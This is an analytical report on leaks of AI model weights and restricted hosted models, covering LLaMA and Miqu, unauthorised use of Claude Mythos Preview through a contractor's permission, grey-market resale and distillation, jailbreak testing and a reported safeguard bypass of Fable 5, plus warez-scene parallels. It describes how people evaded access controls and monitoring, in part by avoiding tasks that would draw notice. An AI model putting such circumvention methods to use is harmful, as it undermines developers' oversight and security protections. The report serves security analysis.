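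Secret thefts are a more serious gap in the record. Hobbyists usually publish weights, but a government or rival company would want to keep stolen ones to itself, and the developer might not notice the theft or choose to announce it. An intruder breached an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The intruder reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models, but the delay shows that a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, studied how to protect weights from a range of attackers and warned that developers would need to start investing heavily in security if AI improved quickly.

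### Why some weights leaked and others did not

| Model | Who had the weights | How long they stayed private | Could the developer trace a copy? | Was open release planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI and a few research partners | Until release, 264 days | Not known | Under consideration |
| NovelAI, 2022 | The company | About 4 days after the product's launch | No known mark | No |
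| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, number unpublished | 6 or 7 days after applications opened | Reportedly, through an identifier | Not for this version |
| Miqu, 2024 | Mistral and selected customers | At most about 4 months after training | Probably, through a watermark | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Meta and possibly launch partners | Until the day before release | Not known | Yes |
| GPT-3 and later closed models | Developers and, for some models, cloud partners | No confirmed public leak | Not known | No |

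The number of people with a copy seems to matter most, for the same reason that a small group hides its access better than a large one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in a thousand would pass on the files, and that the holders act independently. The chance of a leak is about 4% with 40 holders and 63% with 1,000. Meta never published the number of researchers it approved, but a scheme open to applicants around the world requires trusting many more people than one with four partners.

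Limiting weights to a few holders does not contain them if outsiders can break in, as happened at NovelAI. Traceability did not prevent the Miqu leak or, if the report of an identifier is right, the LLaMA leak, although it may have deterred other holders. Plans for open release mainly affect how much a leak harms the developer. The Llama 3.1 405B leak did Meta almost no harm because it already planned to release the weights, while NovelAI lost control of a product it was charging for.

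These comparisons rest on a handful of cases that differed in several ways at once. Few outsiders had GPT-2's weights, but in 2019 there was also no large community eager to run language models at home. By March 2023, ChatGPT had made chatbots famous, and 4chan had a regular discussion devoted to them. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models in the same way as LLaMA, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. The earlier models may have stayed private because their recipients were more careful, or because hardly anyone else wanted them.

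## How well did restricted access to hosted AI models hold in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI offered several hosted models only to chosen users in 2026, and only one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, has a well-supported report of unauthorised use. A few outsiders used it through a service that Anthropic meant for other people. Anthropic did not give users the model's weights, so nobody could post it on a message board as llamanon had posted LLaMA.

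### Mythos Preview from March to June

Early customers were already testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos when its draft announcement leaked on 26 March. The draft, which Fortune (2026) quoted, called it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". From then on, hunters knew the model's name and that people outside Anthropic were using it.

Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the programme, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure critical software. Anthropic supported the work with $100 million in credits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the official price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the credits would have paid for up to 800 billion output tokens.

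The anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg said the Discord group started using the model the same day. In the passage Slashdot quotes, the source said the group combined a contractor's existing permission to evaluate Anthropic's models with information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with AI developers.

The group kept using the model regularly for two weeks. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, and Anthropic said it was investigating. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), Axios reported the same day that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects critical technology in the United States, had no access to Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists the National Security Agency and the Commerce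 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as having access, and adds that the Treasury was trying to get it.

The investigation still seemed to be open five weeks later, on 27 May, when Harris (2026), in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, wrote about "early indications" and facts that still needed checking. Anthropic does not appear to have published a result since then. Its June announcement of the next Mythos models covered the new safeguards in detail but did not mention the Discord group.

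Without a published result, the public doesn't know how many people used the model, what they asked it, when Anthropic shut them out, or whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. The company called the matter "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the access from the press, but it might have used the same cautious words if it already knew.

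Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 original partners, for a total of about 200. TechSpot's June figure of 150 therefore probably counted only the new organisations. If each of them gave the model to as many employees as the original partners had, the number of people with access roughly quadrupled six weeks after the public learned that access had leaked from the smaller group.

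### What did Bloomberg see, and what did it only hear?

Most of the coverage traces back to one Bloomberg story and one short statement from Anthropic. Some claims are better supported than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Somebody in the group could use Mythos Preview in April | Screenshots and a live demonstration that Bloomberg saw |
| The group had used it since 7 April | The anonymous source, and possibly the documents that Bloomberg viewed |
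| The members avoided security tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them | The anonymous source |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The anonymous source |
| They got in through an outside vendor's systems | The anonymous source; Anthropic said it was investigating a report of this |
| The access did not reach Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic, which said it had no evidence that it had |

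Anthropic confirmed an investigation but not the access itself, which is probably less than many readers thought. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* opened by stating that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access, as if the access were established, then quoted the company's more careful statement to the news agency AFP. Bloomberg's live demonstration remains the best evidence that the access was real.

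If the claim about other unreleased models is true, the group may have had a way in before 7 April and only needed to find the new model. The interval of less than a day would then measure how quickly the members found Mythos Preview, and would be weak evidence of how long a new barrier can keep out people without an existing way in.

It is not clear from the published extracts whether the contractor was personally allowed to use Mythos Preview. If so, an authorised user broke the rules by letting friends in, much like a beta tester who shares a game. If not, an old permission gave more access than Anthropic intended, and outsiders could reach the new model without help from anyone authorised to use it.

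Restricted access also began before the announcement. Early customers had the model by 26 March at the latest, and the source did not claim that the group used it then. Counted from that date, the time to first unauthorised access would be at least twelve days. The shorter figure is reasonable for assessing the public programme, which gave many more organisations access, and the longer one for assessing the whole period in which the model was available outside Anthropic.

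### Did the restriction fail?

Several commentators thought restricted access had failed completely. Hart, in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, saw no good excuse for Anthropic letting outsiders into a model it had called too dangerous to release. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release "failed at its weakest link" before the model's abilities became an issue. He thought companies had always underestimated the risk from suppliers. Tech Brew added that if one group had found a way in, others might have too and kept quiet.

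The restriction on Mythos Preview failed by Anthropic's own standard, because the company said that only selected organisations would use the model and that stopped being true almost immediately. But letting in a handful of people is very different from a public release. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale on 7 April, anyone with a credit card, including criminals, could have used it that day.

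The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* called the incident a vendor's security failure as much as a failure to govern the model, because the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at a company it worked with. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights.

This explains well how the access happened, which matters for whoever has to fix the security gap, but it is a weaker defence of Anthropic. The company chose its vendors and decided what their staff could reach, so they were part of the group it had promised to control. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic uses only a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. It should have been able to check what each one could reach, although each vendor may have many workers.

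On a more favourable view, the breach hardly affected the restriction's purpose, which was to give defenders a head start. A few people used their unauthorised access to build simple websites, which did not slow the defenders' work. On the day Bloomberg published its story, Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June.

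Whether the head start survived depends on what else outsiders did with the model. The Next Web judged that the access undermined the logic of Project Glasswing "without entirely defeating it", and warned that good intentions are not a reliable safeguard for a model that can write working attacks by itself. An attacker needs only one serious unrepaired flaw, so the difference between 800 billion tokens for defenders and a few experiments on Discord is less reassuring than it looks.

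Other intruders are the bigger worry. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have got in, since a random online forum had.

Lindner's conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the evidence. A government has far more money and skill than a group of hobbyists, and it could recruit or rob a contractor. But the hobbyists succeeded because one of them happened to hold a useful permission. Their success mainly proves that such permissions existed and that someone misused one for two weeks without Anthropic stopping them, not that everyone with more resources succeeded too.

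Anthropic lost control over who used the model but, as far as anyone knows, kept control of the weights. It probably preserved most of the head start over people like the Discord group, but there is too little public evidence to judge whether it preserved the head start over a foreign intelligence service.

### The unconfirmed reports of June

The second alleged breach was the resale of access to the unreleased Oceanus model in early June, and the evidence for it is much weaker. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic started red teaming new Mythos models, first results* (2026) reported that the model's name appeared in Anthropic's developer console on 3 June. Red teamers, who attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, reportedly got access at about the same time.

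Cyber Security News reported that the seller allegedly used a proxy service based in China. Such a service passes a customer's requests to the model and charges for the answers. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* covered the same story and treated Oceanus as an unconfirmed name from third-party reports, on which Anthropic had not commented.

The alleged price is a little more evidence about whether the reseller had real access. At $16 per million input tokens, it was 36% below the official $25 price of Mythos Preview, an older model than the one being offered. Cyber Security News called $16 a premium, which it was compared with the prices of Anthropic's ordinary models. A seller with real access to something so scarce could probably have charged more, but resellers in this market usually undercut the official price by much more than 36%, so $16 would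 have been expensive by their standards.

Anthropic soon made such an offer pointless for most customers by putting Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, at $10 per million input tokens. Some hunters assumed that Oceanus was an early version of the same model. If so, the buyers had paid 60% more to get it six days sooner, although they may also have got it without the safeguards.

Buyers could not have known which model they were using. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 proxy services and found that many substituted one model for another. According to Tom's Hardware, access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official version scored nearly 84%. The researchers could detect the substitution because they had access to the official version for comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic and its testers had the official Oceanus,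 so a reseller could have sold an older Claude model as Oceanus with little risk of exposure.

The June reports therefore do not establish that access restrictions failed for a second release. They may be true, since testers with access apparently existed and people certainly do resell Claude access. But they could also have been based only on a real model name, a few screenshots and a dishonest advertisement.

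### The grey market in China

The trade in access to Anthropic's public models is much larger and better documented. Many people in China cannot easily buy that access from the company, so they turn to resellers. Tom's Hardware reported that these services operate openly and offer discounts of up to 90%. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described the same discount on Claude Opus 4.8 and called the resellers a "lifeline". The writer admitted to a conflict of interest as a customer and knew about the danger to users' data.

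Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Cyber Security News. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but ordinary customer could reach, so such an account would be hard to pick out by volume alone. Anthropic competes with all three companies, so its accusation should be treated with some caution, but it is well placed to count the traffic on its own service.

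A company with access on this scale can collect millions of answers and use them to train its own model, a process called distillation. The company can keep using that model after Anthropic closes the accounts. Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to build a filter against distillation into Fable 5.

In an efficient black market, a price far above the official one would suggest that a restriction had made a product scarce. The grey market's 90% discount is only weak evidence of the opposite, because some of what the resellers sell is stolen or isn't Claude at all. The genuine product may well cost more than the cheapest offers.

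A ban on customers in one country is also harder to enforce than a restriction to 200 partners. Anthropic's public models have a huge number of legitimate users, and a reseller can get access through any of their accounts. With Mythos Preview, a reseller would have had to find one of the few people with access and persuade them to risk their job. The writer on LessWrong thought stricter identity checks after Mythos might shrink the trade, but added that people were already working on ways around them.

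### Fable 5 moved the gate

Anthropic introduced a different form of restriction on 9 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The public Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 were built on the same underlying model. Project Glasswing's partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which Anthropic expected them to find similar or somewhat stronger.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to users it had chosen. It opened Fable 5 to everybody and used classifiers, separate AI systems that examine the traffic, to catch dangerous requests. If a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

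The arrangement had the same weakness as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scheme, because outsiders could try to get past the safeguards on the public version, which is called jailbreaking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a particular answer or type of answer, while a universal one works across a wide range of requests and would come close to turning Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested for universal jailbreaks before launching Fable 5. Outside researchers, who were offered rewards for finding one, spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found none. One of the company's partners tried 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful request made in a single message about planning or carrying out a cyberattack. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic admitted that it probably could not prevent universal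 jailbreaks completely, but hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect attackers before they succeeded.

The company also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including requests made through other companies' platforms. It said the main reason was new jailbreaks, but the records would also help it reconstruct what intruders like the Discord group had done.

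### The directive of 12 June

The new arrangement lasted three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

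In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. Its advice to clients helps explain why Anthropic did not block only foreign nationals. Many companies build AI models into their own tools, so an employee may use one through a sales program or a coding assistant without logging in to Anthropic's service. A selective block would have required knowing the nationality of the person behind every such request.

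The same difficulty affects any restricted release to organisations, because a developer can approve a company without knowing which employees, contractors and automated programs send requests. Lindner's estimate that a few dozen partner names represent thousands of people is therefore credible.

Anthropic said the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. According to a later company statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was itself a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

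Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but its argument is reasonable if the description is accurate, because a bypass adds little danger if it yields only what other models already provide without one. The government may have seen something worse than the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, or feared that a narrow method would soon lead to a broad one, but outsiders can't tell without the report.

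There was also a suspicion that Mythos had reached China through SK Telecom, a South Korean partner in Project Glasswing. The forecaster FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked organisation had meaningful access before 12 June. FutureSearch was nearly certain that SK Telecom had used the model, but thought it highly questionable to call the company China-linked and believed a political feud had influenced the government's allegations.

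The 20% is a judgement about disputed evidence and depends heavily on what counts as China-linked. The dispute also shows that "containment" is ambiguous. SK Telecom's use was not a leak, because it had Anthropic's permission, but the government wanted access limited to a smaller group than Anthropic did.

### How quickly can a developer switch off a model?

Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but it announced the model's shutdown on the same day it received the order. No one could have shut down LLaMA or the stolen Zelda game this way. For people who worry about restricted models, the shutdown is the best evidence from 2026 in favour of hosted access.

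The shutdown was incomplete. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners still had Mythos Preview, including the network company Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its access. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the older preview was nearly as strong, so some organisations kept almost the same abilities that the government had told Anthropic to withdraw from others.

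In late June the government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. MLex's summary indicates that Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for organisations in the United States.

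Anthropic cut off customers it knew about within hours, but the Discord group used Mythos Preview for at least two weeks because Anthropic first had to detect the intruders. A developer can shut off a hosted model for everyone at any time, but that also cuts off the defenders who need it. To stop only the intruders, the developer has to find them among the legitimate users, and a contractor's account that asks for simple websites looks normal.

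### Releases with no reported breach

OpenAI began a restricted release of its own in late June by offering GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company did this at the request of the US government, which it told about the partners' participation. OpenAI planned to make the three models in the family, called Sol, Terra and Luna, generally available within weeks. The company objected to the arrangement becoming permanent, saying that it kept the best tools from ordinary users and defenders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reported.

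According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, partners could use the models only through the API and the programming tool Codex, and the models were not in ChatGPT. An organisation could not sign up by itself and needed an account representative at OpenAI. Neither OpenAI's documents nor Sobhan's article mentions any unauthorised use.

OpenAI had also released two models for cybersecurity work that spring. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out about a week after Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasted GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to thousands of developers, with Anthropic's approach of selecting a few companies.

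| Restricted release | Start | Who had access | Unauthorised use in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, early testing | By 26 March | A small group of customers | None |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Yes, reportedly from the first day |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Mid-April | Thousands of developers | None |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | None |
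| "Oceanus" | 3 June, reportedly | Red teamers | Alleged resale within hours, unconfirmed |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Partners in Project Glasswing | None confirmed |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Late June | A small group of partners | None |

GPT-5.4-Cyber had the most users of these models but did not leak, possibly because few people wanted to break in. Professionals with a good reason could apply for access, and hobbyists gained little prestige from a model that thousands of developers already had. GPT-5.5-Cyber was not much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview, in contrast, was famous, and Anthropic had no plans to sell it to the public.

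GPT-5.6 was probably more tempting, but people who wanted to try it expected to get it within weeks, so an insider would have risked a job just to give friends a short preview. The partners also knew that the government had been told about them, which may have made them more careful. These explanations fit the cases, but seven releases are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of fame, duration and luck, and one of the seven may not have happened as described.

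The absence of reported breaches is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the published accounts date from the first days of a release, before a later breach could have come to light. The failure to contain Mythos Preview became known only because someone talked to Bloomberg, and for the two weeks before that, its entry in the table would also have been "None".

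## What slows leaks down?

A company has the most control over a leak before it happens, when it can still decide who gets the product and what each person can do with it. After a leak, the company depends on websites, courts and the police, which usually act more slowly than people copy files.

### Fewer holders and narrower permissions

The simplest measure is to give the product to fewer people. It has diminishing returns, because an intruder can break in without help from anyone who holds a copy. Suppose each of *n* holders has a daily chance *p* of leaking the product, and outsiders have a daily chance *h* of breaking in. If these chances are small and independent, the average wait for the first leak is about

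1 ÷ (n × p + h) days

With invented values of 1 in 20,000 for *p* and 1 in 200 for *h*, 200 holders would keep the secret for 67 days on average and 50 holders for 133 days. Removing three quarters of the holders only doubles that time, because most of the remaining risk comes from break-ins. If the product is meant to help defenders, the cut also deprives every excluded organisation of that help.

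A company can also limit each permission to one product and revoke it when the job ends. This might have stopped the group that used Mythos Preview, because the group reportedly relied on a contractor's existing permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. These limits add paperwork and slow testing.

Narrow permissions don't help when the leaker is supposed to have the product. *Release Groups & Digital Copyright Piracy* (Basamanowicz, 2011) describes two film critics who received discs for review and sold them to warez groups. One sold an estimated 117 films before their DVD release.

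### Marked copies

A company that gives each recipient a slightly different copy can trace a leak to its source, and recipients who know this may be more careful. Microsoft built such a system into test versions of Windows. According to BetaWiki's *Leak prevention in Microsoft Windows*, each copy needed a small fingerprint file and a matching entry in the system's settings. If either was missing, Windows failed to start or crashed at unpredictable times. Microsoft later encrypted most of the fingerprint, which made it harder for collectors to read.

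Mistral's watermark did not prevent the Miqu leak, and nobody can count the leaks that fear of being traced has prevented. A watermark also identifies a copy rather than a person. Goldman (2004), in *Warez Trading and Criminal Copyright Infringement*, notes a similar problem with online accounts, where a defendant can say that somebody stole or shared the password.

### Monitoring and identity checks

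Monitoring is meant to catch intruders while they are using a hosted model, but they are hard to pick out because there are so few of them. Suppose a model has 10,000 authorised users and five intruders, and its monitoring system flags 80% of intruders and 1% of authorised users. It would flag four intruders and 100 innocent people, so 96% of its alarms would be false. The developer could investigate all 104 accounts, but that would mean reading a lot of legitimate customers' confidential work.

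Identity checks are meant to keep outsiders from getting an account. They make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts, but they don't reveal whether a real employee will later let a friend in. They also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or employer.

Vetting did not keep police out of the warez scene, even though its members risk prison if they admit the wrong person. In 2004 and 2005, according to Eve, an FBI agent ran two servers that release groups joined and used. A member of the scene had said of the police in a 1997 interview that "invite only isn't going to keep them out". If criminals with so much to lose could not recognise an undercover agent, a software company would probably struggle to recognise a well-prepared spy.

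### Takedowns, lawsuits and prosecutions

Takedown requests work on websites that want to obey the law, and they make a leaked file harder for casual users to find. But they can also make the file more desirable. Eve argues that when police shut down the scene's archives, old releases become scarcer and access to them brings more prestige.

Prosecutors at first had trouble charging people who gave software away, because criminal copyright law required a commercial motive. In 1994 they instead charged a student, David LaMacchia, with wire fraud for running a bulletin board where people exchanged copyrighted programs, but the judge dismissed the case. Congress closed the gap in 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act, which counted swapping files as financial gain and made copying above a certain retail value a crime whatever the motive. According to Goldman, courts had convicted more than 80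 warez traders under the act or related laws by February 2004 and sent 20 of them to jail.

Companies can also pursue the insider who leaked the software. Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft employee, sent unreleased Windows 8 updates to a French blogger in 2012. The blogger asked another person to check some leaked code, and that person alerted Microsoft. The company then searched the blogger's account on Hotmail, its own email service. Kibkalo pleaded guilty, and in June 2014 a court in Seattle sentenced him to three months in prison. The search of a customer's email caused such an outcry that Microsoft promised to refer similar cases to the police.

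In July 2025 Apple sued Jon Prosser, who had published videos showing the design of its next iPhone software months before Apple presented it. Apple alleged that an acquaintance of one of its employees had used the employee's development phone to show Prosser the software on a video call. Prosser disputed Apple's account. In October the court clerk entered a default against him for not responding in time, which is a procedural step and not a finding that the allegations were true. Apple had already presented the software when it sued, so the case could only punish this leak and discourage future leaks.

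### Where release groups are vulnerable

Basamanowicz looked for points at which police or publishers could interrupt a warez group's work. The study covers 93 people convicted after three American operations (Buccaneer, Fastlink and Site Down) between 2001 and 2005. The operations were large but led to relatively few immediate arrests. At the launch of Site Down, for example, US agents carried out 70 raids and arrested four people (Mark, 2005, *DOJ Hits Warez Networks*).

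Basamanowicz used the court files to write a "crime script", a list of a crime's steps and who carries out each one. The steps follow the division of labour Chandra described: supply, cracking, testing and packaging, after which couriers spread the files.

| Main role | Defendants | Sent to prison | Can police see this work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group leaders | 11 | 7 | Partly |
| Suppliers | 16 | 4 | Often, unless they buy the product legally or get it through their job |
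| Crackers | 5 | 0 | No |
| Testers and packagers | 2 | 2 | No |
| Couriers | 5 | 2 | Partly |
| Server operators | 19 | 9 | Partly |
| Not recorded | 35 | 5 | |

Basamanowicz considered cracking the best step to target, because few people have the skill and a group cannot release a protected program without it. Yet none of the five convicted crackers went to prison, while both testers did, even though almost anybody can test a film or a game. Basamanowicz recommends that police watch suppliers and couriers, who are more visible, to find the crackers behind them.

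Harder copy protection can backfire, because crackers enjoy a challenge. Basamanowicz therefore suggests that publishers use protection that appears to have been cracked but causes faults much later, after a group has tested and released its copy. In 1992 a cracked version of the design program 3D Studio seemed to work but slowly damaged its users' models, which embarrassed the group that released it. A corrected crack soon followed, so the trick gained only a little time. Such protection could also damage a paying customer's work by mistake.

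The study tested neither proposal, and the court files are biased because they describe people the police caught. The small number of crackers could mean that crackers are rare or that they are good at hiding. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also wrote much of the material, and they had opposite reasons to exaggerate or play down each person's role.

Among 32 people convicted in Operation Copy Cat, a part of Site Down, who went to prison seems to have depended heavily on where the police were looking. Only three were imprisoned, for 15, 18 and 30 months, and all three had helped run the servers that the FBI was using as a trap. As many as five others were about as well connected in the network but avoided prison.

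The script only partly fits AI models. Leaked weights usually have no copy protection to remove, which is why hobbyists could run the NovelAI and LLaMA models so soon after they leaked. Without a cracking step, the police have no scarce specialist to arrest. The developer has to stop the supplier, because anyone with enough computing power can run the leaked weights.

### Did the raids reduce the number of releases?

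Chandra states that police operations have had no effect on how much the warez scene releases. For example, a group called VISPER released a game with the message "We're Back" on 16 December 2001, five days after the Buccaneer raids. The release shows that one group was active again, but not that the whole scene had recovered.

The general claim rests on a single study, *Police Operations 3.0* (Décary-Hétu, 2014). It used an interrupted time series, which measures the trend before an event and checks whether the level or trend changes afterwards. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) reports that the study found no significant change in the number of active groups or of files released after several large international police operations.

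"No significant change" is a weaker statement than "no effect". Release numbers vary widely anyway, and a sharp fall that lasts a few weeks can go undetected in data that covers years.

The raids on the Sparks Group in August 2020 cut the scene's output from 1,944 releases on the Wednesday before the raids to 168 a week later, according to TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020). Police had seized some of the scene's private servers, and many operators switched theirs off as a precaution. No new games or e-books came out for several days.

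TorrentFreak's *'Pirate' Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021) followed the weekly totals for five months.

| Week | New releases | Share of the level before the raids |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raids | 12,776 | 100% |
| First full week after | 3,680 | 29% |
| Second full week after | 4,463 | 35% |
| January 2021 | 11,759 | 92% |

If the recovery was steady, the scene produced very roughly 95,000 fewer releases than it would have at its earlier pace, or seven to eight weeks of normal output. The estimate uses a single week in August as its starting point, and television schedules alone could have changed the number of releases by January. Some groups may have delayed releases rather than dropped them. Music releases reached a two-week high on the Sunday after the raids, which suggests those groups were catching up.

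Online drug markets reacted similarly. In November 2014 police in Europe and the United States shut down several of them and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that the effect of the shutdowns lasted less than two months. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise, and some of the remaining dealers moved to surviving markets.

So the raids slowed releases for a few weeks or months. Eve adds that the scene returned with tighter security each time, which presumably made the next investigation harder. A developer also can't rely on a raid to protect a particular launch, since the Buccaneer investigation took well over a year.

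### Official previews as a substitute for leaks

A company can also give enthusiasts test versions itself. On 30 September 2014 Microsoft announced the Windows Insider Program, which let anyone install test versions of Windows and comment on them, according to Neowin's *Windows Insider Program is 10 years old* (2024). Microsoft's *How to get people who installed a leaked build to stop using* (2016) explains that earlier leaks had shown outsiders features that were still buggy and ugly, and that people guessed wrongly at their purpose. The developers also lost the chance to discuss the features with partner companies first.

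Leaks continued after the programme began. Collectors found unannounced builds on Microsoft's update server four months later, and the first build of Windows 11 leaked in 2021. Nobody seems to have counted leaks before and after 2014 to see whether they became rarer. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because builds that collectors would once have had to get from a tester were now free downloads and no longer counted as leaks.

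Microsoft's own decisions are better evidence than anyone's memory. The 2016 article describes leaked builds as a problem from "the days before" the programme. More tellingly, Microsoft removed the fingerprint system early in its work on the Windows 10 Anniversary Update, released in 2016. BetaWiki attributes this to the growing importance of the Insider Program. If Microsoft had still worried greatly about leaked test builds, it would probably have kept a system it had already built. This suggests leaks had become less harmful to Microsoft, whether or not there were fewer of them.

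Demand for leaks should also have fallen, because the programme gave people so much to try. Business Insider's *How Microsoft got out of its vacuum* put the programme's membership at 10 million and quoted Dona Sarkar, who ran it, as saying that Microsoft technically released Windows every week. But features left out of the programme were still worth leaking. Microsoft had kept the new look of Windows 11 out of its previews to save it for the announcement, and the leaked build revealed it.

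Hidden features then became a major target. Microsoft often puts a new feature in a preview build but turns it on for only some testers. Enthusiasts responded with ViVeTool, a program that turns on such features early. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally revealed that it had a similar program for its own staff, according to BetaNews' *Leaked* (2023).

In *Windows 11 Insiders may finally be getting better testing access*, Brinkmann (2026) called this gradual rollout one of the most frustrating parts of being an Insider, because people join to test new features and then have to wait for them. In April 2026, a well-known leaker called Phantom of Earth found that Microsoft was preparing a page, hidden in a preview build, where testers could switch on features themselves.

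Companies can't offer previews as easily when the product is dangerous. Microsoft loses little if a stranger tries an unfinished Start menu, but an open preview of Mythos would have given attackers the abilities that Anthropic wanted to restrict. A preview with safeguards is a compromise that would have satisfied someone who only wanted to build websites with the newest model, but not someone who wanted what others couldn't get.

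### What works for hosted models, and what works for weights?

Most of these measures protect hosted models better than weights, because the developer of a hosted model can still act after an outsider gets in.

| Measure | Hosted model | Weights | Patient, state-backed intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer holders | Useful, but excludes defenders | Very useful before a leak | Helps, but cannot stop a break-in |
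| Permissions for one product | Useful | Useful inside the company | Helps until the intruder recruits the right person |
| Marked copies | Accounts serve the same purpose | May deter recipients and identify the source | Little use if the copy never becomes public |
| Monitoring of use | Useful, if the developer can spot intruders | Impossible once the copy runs elsewhere | Weak against someone who imitates a normal user |
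| Takedowns | Can remove stolen passwords and resellers' offers | Slow the spread but recall nothing | No use |
| Lawsuits and prosecutions | Deter insiders and resellers | Deter insiders | Little use against people abroad whom a state protects |
| Identity checks | Useful against mass accounts | Useful only before the developer hands over a copy | Weak against a convincing false identity |
| Official previews | Reduce curiosity | Reduce curiosity, but can't be withdrawn | No use |

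Licences are another weak protection for weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people in China used Meta's published models for military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this. Meta could object but had no way to switch the models off.

RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights describes five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attacks than the last. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professionals looking for easy targets. The third is meant for criminal organisations and disloyal insiders. The fourth should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

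RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely guarded systems and reduce the number of people with access to the weights. These steps slow research, because staff can't freely copy a model to wherever they need it. RAND also judged that no developer could yet reach its fifth security level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

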